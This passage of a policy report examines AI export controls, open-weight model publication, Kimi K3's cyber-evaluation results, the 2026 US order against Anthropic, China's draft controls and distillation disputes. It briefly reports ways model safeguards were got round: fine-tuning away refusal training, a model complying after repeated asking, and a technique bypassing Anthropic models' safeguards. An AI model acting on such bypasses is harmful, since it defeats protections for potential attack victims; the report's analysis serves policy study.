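The UAE gives similar reasons for buying American chips. Its officials want "sovereign AI", meaning that sensitive work in health, finance and defence stays under Emirati law. Eric Leandri, who runs Aleria, told The National (*UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026) that only about 30 per cent of the work needs this protection, but that it is the most critical part. The chips remain subject to American law, so the UAE has more control over its data than over its chip supply.

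Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes three risks for importers: a supplier may raise its prices, ration computing power when it runs short, or cut the buyer off. A second supplier helps with all three, but Leicht thinks no country can fully protect itself against a cut-off at a bearable cost. He would prefer most countries to rely mainly on the United States, though he accepts that some will do well by playing it off against China.

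The UAE's ambassador has rejected that approach, saying "We are not hedging." The UAE and Saudi Arabia are now exposed to the fortunes of a single company, Nvidia, and Hancock (2026) warns in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that turmoil there could complicate their plans. Singapore has kept more options open. It belongs to Pax Silica, but its national language model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

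Washington may make such a position harder to hold. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI, warning that any that joined China's new organisation would lose their place in the US-led coalition. The department had not yet sent the letter, and the reported threat concerned joining the organisation, not using Chinese models.

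## What can export controls do once model weights are published?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, export controls can do almost nothing about the file. They can still limit the chips that run the model, some of the services around it and the private versions that companies build from it. A government can also act before the developer publishes. Washington has tried to control AI models twice since January 2025, and Beijing proposed its own controls in October 2026. None of these measures applies to weights that are already public.

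### Running and adapting a downloaded model

An open-weight model is a set of large files that anyone can download from a public website. To run it, the user needs a program, usually free, that loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a response to the user's text. Once the files and program are downloaded, the model works without an internet connection, and its developer can't see who is using it or why.

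To run a published model, a user mainly needs hardware with enough memory to hold the weights, plus some room for the conversation in progress. The memory the weights take up is their number multiplied by the storage for each one. Developers usually publish weights at one or two bytes each, but users can round them to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. At half a byte each, 27 billion weights take up 13.5 gigabytes. A good laptop can hold that, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, has run Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his.

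The biggest open-weight models are about a hundred times larger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of national dependence on foreign AI, reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 18 of them, and in practice a user would want 24, in three servers of eight. At the price in the Earthmade indictment, three servers cost about $840,000, which a government ministry can afford. A restricted company can rent that many without coming near BIS's data-centre threshold of 759 H100s, which is enough for 31 copies of the model.

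The simplest way for users to adapt a model is to supply instructions and documents with each question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the user's own examples, such as a police force's case files or an army's manuals.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes many chips, so most users use low-rank adaptation instead. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, and a grid with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million weights. The method freezes this grid and trains two thin ones, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product it adds to the original. Together the thin grids contain 262,144 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the original. A single H100 can adapt a 27-billion-parameter model this way, and the result fits on a memory stick.

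The same method can remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The institute's testers didn't need to reverse it when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, because the model complied after they asked again a few times. The other usual safeguards, such as monitoring customers and banning abusers, work only if the developer controls access to the model.

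Nobody can undo publication, because deleting the original files leaves everyone else's copies in place. A licence restrains only users who fear a lawsuit. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, but a foreign army is unlikely to be deterred by it.

Publication also makes onward leakage largely irrelevant. A Russian agency that wants Kimi K3 can download it without an intermediary in Kazakhstan. The remaining concern is what each user does with the model.

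### The exemption for published technology

US export regulations don't apply to technology or software that its owner has released to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough, though special conditions apply to some encryption code. Even a company on the Entity List can therefore download published files. The reasoning is that requiring a licence for something anyone can already read would burden researchers without keeping it from an adversary.

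The multilateral rules contain a similar exemption. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that a government could treat an AI model as either software or technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, which were not written with such models in mind. Unlisted software is generally controlled only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology must be "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A general chatbot would usually meet neither test, but a model trained on sonar recordings to guide a listed torpedo might qualify. Governments interpret these phrases differently, so the same model may need a licence in one country but not in another.

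Even a model that passes one of the tests is generally exempt if it is in the public domain. But if a custom licence forbids users to pass the weights to certain countries, a lawyer might argue that the developer hasn't released them "without restrictions", although anyone can still get them.

Catch-all controls cover unlisted software for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and for military use in countries under a UN arms embargo. They don't cover conventional military use by most armies. SIPRI says that even where a control applies, officials may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove that a transfer took place.

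Private adaptations are easier to control. A company might fine-tune a public model on its own drone footage and sell the result to an army. The base model is exempt, but the adapted version isn't public, and its training data helps to show what the company designed it for. SIPRI notes that many arms producers build or commission such data sets. The United States can also control some services, so an American engineer may need permission to help a Chinese military-intelligence agency adapt a model that the agency could download for itself.

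SIPRI suggests adding sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the control lists and extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. These changes would help control private versions of a model, but they wouldn't affect a public base model unless governments also narrowed the exemption. SIPRI warns that controlling every transfer of general-purpose models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

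### Who builds on open-weight models?

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead in publishing them. Even countries that compete with China use the Chinese models. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, which the government's AI programme partly funded. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Another Japanese developer, Abeja, used public money to build a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore also chose Qwen for its Sea-Lion model.

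Indian businesses also use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. There is no good count of users, because one download can serve a whole ministry and one engineer may download the same model twenty times. The Rakuten case suggests that some products are built on Chinese models without their buyers knowing.

The clearest public examples of military use of published models come from China and the United States, not from states with weak export controls. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use but did not prevent it. The tool was probably weak, since the researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence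 agencies and contractors, and Scale AI announced a version called Defense Llama. In 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

Evidence about smaller armed forces is much harder to find, but they may still be using these models. An army that downloads one leaves no customs record or licence application and has little reason to announce it.

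### How capable is Kimi K3 at hacking?

Governments deciding whether to restrict a model worry most about its hacking ability, which they can test. In July 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

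One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scores its progress towards a working attack. The other simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The comparison below includes GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at these tasks. The closed models' average of 76 per cent comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

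| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Even one success means that a downloadable model can attack a small, badly protected network by itself once someone has given it initial access. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders and its designers had built in a route to the end.

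The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably narrower for an ordinary attacker than the scores suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a paying customer would get the safeguarded versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Britain's AISI has also measured how many months open models trail closed ones, by finding the earlier closed model that each open one matches. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February, and about as well on simulated networks as one from November 2025. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI cautions that these gaps don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

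### The US control on weights

The United States first tried to control the export of model weights with control-list entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions for companies in close partner countries. BIS excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each better open release would therefore have freed more closed models from the control.

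The Diffusion Rule's entry on model weights applied to the weights themselves but not to their use. A customer in Jakarta could type questions into an American model without a licence, because the customer received only answers. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody found out how the entry would have worked in practice.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the American developer Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, could use the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

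Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It could therefore comply with the letter only by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government was worried about hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed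 it and didn't need to.

The letter's legal basis was unusual. BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule against exports to military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. It also treated online access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the opposite view of cloud software. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

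The department relaxed the order on 26 June, letting some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and lifted it on 30 June. Access returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the fix was a single safety filter against the technique, reviewed by CAISI. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

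If one filter was enough to end the dispute, a narrower order might have been enough from the start. Still, the episode shows how much control a government has over a closed model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening because customers had never held the weights. The same letter to Moonshot's engineers in August could not have withdrawn Kimi K3, because the model was already on other people's computers.

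### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls of its own, in a revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. They would ban the export of some hacking tools and of models trained on what China classes as "core data". Other powerful models would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three thresholds for a model's core technology, which includes its weights and source code, and any one of them is enough:

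- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models had passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

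The two thresholds give such different results because most large Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. A standard estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses 95 billion at a time. Training it on 30 trillion word fragments, a plausible amount, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If it used all its parameters at once, training would take 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, well over the threshold for training operations.

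The parameter threshold is easy to avoid, since a developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but harder to apply. The draft names no ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that a place on one narrow list, such as the most used or most efficiently trained models, might be enough to meet the test.

Like the American rules, China's draft export curbs exempt technology that is already public. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

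It is less clear what happens when a developer first publishes a model above the thresholds. The ministry promises to license open-source technology automatically, as soon as the company files. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks it is still uncertain what this promise will mean in practice. The rule will do little more than register releases if officials approve every filing, but if they can refuse, Beijing will be able to decide which of its companies' models the rest of the world can download.

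The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. One part took effect on 16 October, and companies must now register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad.

Chinese developers have become more cautious too. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their new models. The proposed ban may explain some of this, though Alibaba could also have commercial reasons to withhold the weights. Leaving hacking material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse,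 because a user who wants the missing skill has to train it back in. But it isn't a complete solution, and it also makes the model less useful to defenders.

### Should developers publish their weights?

Supporters of open release argue first that it widens access. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and can adapt it to a language that the big developers neglect. It may also save money. In hacking tests on a simulated network, AISI estimated that one long run cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers pay the same low prices as hospitals.

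Open weights also let outside researchers examine how a model works internally, and AISI's model transparency team depends on this for some of its research. Critics reply that a developer can give selected researchers access without giving it to everyone. That would allow much of the safety work, but the developer would choose who examines its model. Published weights also don't include the training data or the code that prepared it, so a researcher may find a strange behaviour without learning where it came from.

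The June order strengthened the argument that open-weight models make countries more independent. European lawmakers called Washington's power over the Anthropic models a "kill switch", and no foreign government can switch off a model already running on a country's own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several for countries without a leading developer. A downloaded model protects a country from losing what it already has, but the country can still fall behind as the model ages. The country also needs chips, probably American ones, and the next version may need Beijing's approval. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that the hedge is more exposed to politics than people assume.

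The case against open release is that misuse can't be stopped once it begins. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Closed models are misused too. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected that campaign because it could see how customers were using its model, but DeepSeek can't monitor copies running on other people's servers.

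Keeping a model closed achieves little when an equally capable one is already public, as is the case for most new releases. But delaying the first open model with a dangerous new ability by a few months gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the help of closed models. It is unclear how much they would repair, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, that many organisations have left unfixed for years.

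## How does the know-how travel?

Published weights give a country a finished model but not the ability to build the next one. Part of that ability is written down in papers, code and chip designs, which travel as easily as any other file. The rest is tacit and mostly moves with people when they study abroad or change jobs.

### What bomb designers couldn't write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known argument that tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that designing a nuclear bomb takes practised judgement that no document contains. If the designers all retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge, by contrast, as knowledge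 that people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy without personal contact.

The evidence, reprinted with small changes in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it in five lectures. The first staffing plan allowed for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The laboratory grew partly because it took on extra work purifying plutonium, but also because tasks that had looked like routine engineering turned out to be hard.

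MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and looked at how other states got the bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram in June 1945, but it didn't test its first bomb until August 1949. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, so missing skill can't explain the whole delay. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the Soviet and British programmes, which both began by trying to reproduce an American design, looked more like reinvention than copying.

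The Nth Country Experiment, however, is evidence that newcomers can design a bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three physicists with no weapons background to do this in the 1960s. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build anything, and experienced Livermore staff told them how their hypothetical tests would have turned out. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that newcomers have some advantages, because earlier programmes give them an idea of how hard the task is and they can learn some of the skills in civilian work.

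### Does the argument hold for AI?

Running a finished model takes little hands-on experience, since the software is free and a chatbot can explain the error messages. Training a large model is closer to the nuclear case. Papers describe the general method, but a run on thousands of chips fails in ways that a run on eight doesn't, and engineers learn to handle those failures mainly through experience. A country that can't get a large cluster therefore can't easily train people to run one. A Chinese company that rents a cluster in Johor gets the practice as well as the model.

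AI engineers learn faster than bomb designers could because they can run dozens of small experiments in a week, whereas a weapons designer might wait months for a single test.

AI agents are a bigger problem for the argument. Developers now train coding models on huge numbers of practice tasks, and the resulting skill is stored in a file of weights. MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that practised skill stays in people and cannot be stored in a file.

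Some companies already use models for work that once needed experienced staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop training environments and research model designs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used it to launch and monitor training runs. Both companies already had plenty of skilled engineers, so neither case shows that a ministry with none could train a leading model by following an agent's advice. The ministry would also need someone who could notice when the advice was wrong. The tacit-knowledge argument probably holds best now for the newest methods at the largest scale, because few people have practised them and little about them appears in any model's training data.

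### Studying and working abroad

The US deemed-export rule controls part of what foreign engineers learn in the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen, the government treats that as an export to Iran, as the law firm Buchalter (2026) explains. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to Iran.

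The rule doesn't cover permanent residents, published information, ordinary university courses, or research the university is free to publish. A doctoral student can spend five years learning to train models in an American laboratory without anything legally counting as an export. BIS has also made exceptions for companies. When it restricted the technology for a new type of transistor in 2024, it excluded some deemed exports to avoid disruption, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies*.

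The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter named deemed exports, and so it covered the company's own foreign engineers. Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted those engineers for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify any such item.

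Recipient states rarely have a deemed-export rule, so a Malaysian engineer who explains something to a Chinese colleague in Kuala Lumpur hasn't exported anything. Some states control intangible transfers, meaning technology that leaves the country by email, download or conversation. Singapore's and Malaysia's laws, for example, cover sending listed technology abroad electronically, but the lists contain little about training AI models.

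Stricter rules on students would not have stopped DeepSeek. In 2025 the Hoover Institution at Stanford studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Few recipient states have universities that could train such a team, so most need to recruit from abroad.

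### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia recruit

The UAE founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate university in Abu Dhabi, in 2019 and hired Eric Xing from Carnegie Mellon University to run it. The country's AI minister said that 120,000 people worked in AI or related fields there in 2023, four times as many as two years earlier. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy set a target of training 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030, and in 2021 the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, to lead its AI programme. Both the UAE's count and the Saudi target must include many people who use AI tools but have never trained a large model.

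A small team can matter more than the totals. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It trained the model on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. Several of the engineers behind the Falcon models left that year to found Adaptive ML, a company in Paris and New York. The institute kept the weights and code but had to replace the engineers' experience.

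An American who takes a job in Abu Dhabi generally needs no export licence unless the work involves controlled technology or certain military and intelligence users. Arms-export rules are stricter because they also cover personal services. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military employees agreed to pay about $1.7 million for conduct that included providing hacking services to the UAE without the required licence. Since October 2022 BIS has similarly required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip factories in China, but it has no general equivalent for training AI models.

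Onward movement is even harder to control. An engineer who learns to run a big cluster in Abu Dhabi can later take a job in Shenzhen. The old employer may be able to enforce a confidentiality agreement, but it can't stop the engineer from using general experience.

### Joint laboratories, suppliers and theft

Joint research can spread know-how without anyone changing jobs. In 2023 KAUST and two institutions in Shenzhen produced AceGPT, an Arabic-language model built on Meta's Llama 2. The Financial Times reported that some KAUST academics feared the university would lose access to American chips because of such ties. American controls don't apply to research results that the partners publish. European Union rules cover technical assistance with listed items for some military uses, and Britain vets many foreign researchers and postgraduate students in sensitive subjects. A state with weak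 controls usually lacks such vetting, and may not want it while it is trying to attract those researchers and students.

Suppliers also teach their customers. A US licence exception lets the seller of a lawfully exported machine provide the minimum technology needed to install, run, maintain and repair it, so basic instruction comes with the purchase. State-backed packages may add more training. A recipient state with weak controls has little power to stop the trained staff from using their skills elsewhere.

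Theft mostly falls under trade-secret and espionage law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI data centres while he was setting up a business in China. He had circulated a document saying that his company had experience with Google's platform and only needed to replicate and upgrade it. The Soviet experience with Fuchs's diagram suggests that replicating the platform would have been harder than that implies, though Ding had worked on such systems himself. World Trade Organization rules oblige members to protect trade secrets, so most recipient states have some trade-secret law. They are more likely to lack investigators who can recognise stolen AI code, or the will to pursue a case for a foreign company.

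### What distillation copies

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone who built it. In distillation, the developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Companies openly distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object to competitors covertly distilling their models in violation of their terms of service.

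A student model can learn from the teacher's answers what good work looks like, but not how the teacher's developers chose their data or what they tried that failed. The student's developer still needs a good model to start from, chips and engineers to train it, and new answers whenever the teacher improves. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the practice helps China remain "an even faster follower". Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, which fits that description, although a shortage of chips could produce the same gap. Copying a model's abilities is also becoming harder to separate from copying its developers' skill, because a student that is good at programming can help build its own successor.

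In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven developers. The periods differ in length, so the figures below are daily averages, calculated by dividing each total by the number of days.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Daily average in the September figures |
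|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, over 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, over 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

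Some of these exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers its answers.

Nobody knows how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. A proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it compares volumes of data instead. The exchanges alleged in February contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), while one of the data sets behind DeepSeek's R1 model had about 6.4 billion. CNAS says that even a third of the total would be larger than that data set by "orders of magnitude", but it would be only 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was about 1 per cent of the total, which is smaller than the R1 data set. The September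 figures are stronger evidence.

### The accusations against Moonshot

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts in July. It linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users belonged together. The surge in these prompts on 24 and 25 July came after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, so the answers can't have helped train the launched version.

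The White House had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports both the accusation and a reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, leaving 15 days to train a frontier model. Xian's date for Fable is wrong, because Anthropic had released the model before 12 June and only restored access to it on 1 July. But Anthropic's September account doesn't support the accusation either. In it, Anthropic says that Moonshot sent the great majority of its relayed requests to Opus models, and that Zhipu was the company that tried Fable and gave up.

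In September, China's Commerce Ministry responded to an advisory from several US agencies by calling the American allegations groundless and saying that developers everywhere use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek had made no public comment on OpenAI's claims by late February (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Some experts told Moonshot's accusers that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. These objections to calling distillation theft don't show that it never happened. Most of the detailed evidence that it did comes from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders can't inspect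 their logs.

Ordinary export controls are of little use here, because a chatbot's answer usually isn't controlled technology. The American companies rely instead on their terms of service, fraud law and identity checks. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish distillers, but it isn't law. Most of the 5,380 accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where even very good customs inspections would not have helped because there were no goods to inspect.

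### Do controls on people backfire?

Critics argue that restricting researchers can hurt the controlling state more than its rival. Their classic example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who came under suspicion in 1950. The United States let him leave in 1955 for China, where he later led the missile programme.

More recently, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire*, after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The United States has a lot to lose, because roughly nine in ten Chinese graduates of its science and engineering doctoral programmes have historically stayed. However, the survey measured fear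 during a wave of investigations, not the effect of export licensing, and many people who think about leaving never do.

Supporters of controls reply that the deemed-export rule is much narrower than that campaign, because it leaves publishable research alone and applies only to specified technology. They can also point to Ding's conviction as proof that insiders do take secrets. These are good arguments for requiring a licence before a foreign engineer sees a chip's design files, but they do little to justify the June order, which made no distinction by nationality or job.

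## What happened when earlier dual-use technologies spread?

Centrifuges, machine tools, supercomputers, drones, encryption and spyware all reached buyers that at least one government had wanted to keep them from. They took anywhere from days to decades to spread. None of them closely resembles AI as a whole, so the useful comparisons are with particular items, such as a chip or a file of model weights.

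### Centrifuge parts made in Malaysia

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins at about the speed of sound to separate out the uranium that reactors and bombs need. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, built a network of foreign middlemen to supply it and later used them to sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or making around a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London.

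A small factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, made some of the parts. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed an order worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million) with SCOPE, an engineering company with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not a controlled item, from a German company's Singapore subsidiary and cut the parts from it. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, supervised the work and took back each drawing as soon as the part was ready. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. SCOPE's staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

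According to a New York Times account on PBS Frontline/World, spy satellites followed the last shipment of Libya's centrifuge parts to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship at Taranto, in Italy, and removed five containers. The Royal Malaysia Police list more than 25,000 parts from them, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, that was enough for about a fifth of the Libyan plant. The containers held no rotors, the hardest part to make.

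Malaysia had no law that covered the parts. A law might not have stopped them, because Malaysia's own nuclear experts couldn't tell for certain from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. No country on the route saw the whole machine. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on how one country could design a component, another make it, a third ship it and a fourth assemble it. The seizure depended on intelligence, not customs checks. Tahir told the police that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai, and that it arrived without trouble. The police were defending Malaysia's reputation, so their finding that SCOPE's managers knew nothing deserves some caution.

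Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant. The network's exposure led to Resolution 1540 the following year, but Malaysia didn't pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. That law covers transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports, which helps explain Malaysia's high score for legislation in the Peddling Peril Index. Iran kept what it had bought. Tahir said he had sent Iran two containers of used centrifuges in the mid-1990s for about $3 million in cash.

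The route resembles those in the AI chip cases, with a Malaysian company, a trading hub and a false description. But an AI server is a finished product with a serial number, and a trained inspector can recognise one. However, Malaysia also lawfully imports AI servers in large numbers, which makes a diverted shipment harder to spot. Smuggling servers also takes less organisation. David Albright, who worked on the Peddling Peril Index, suggested at a 2010 discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment that networks as wide as Khan's are rare because they are hard to orchestrate. Libya needed a million parts and the skill to assemble them, whereas a Chinese buyer can use a single smuggled server within days.

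### Did foreign help lead to the bomb?

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear help makes a weapons programme more likely, and they disagree about ordinary civilian help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at "sensitive" assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He didn't count power reactors or scientific exchanges. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000.

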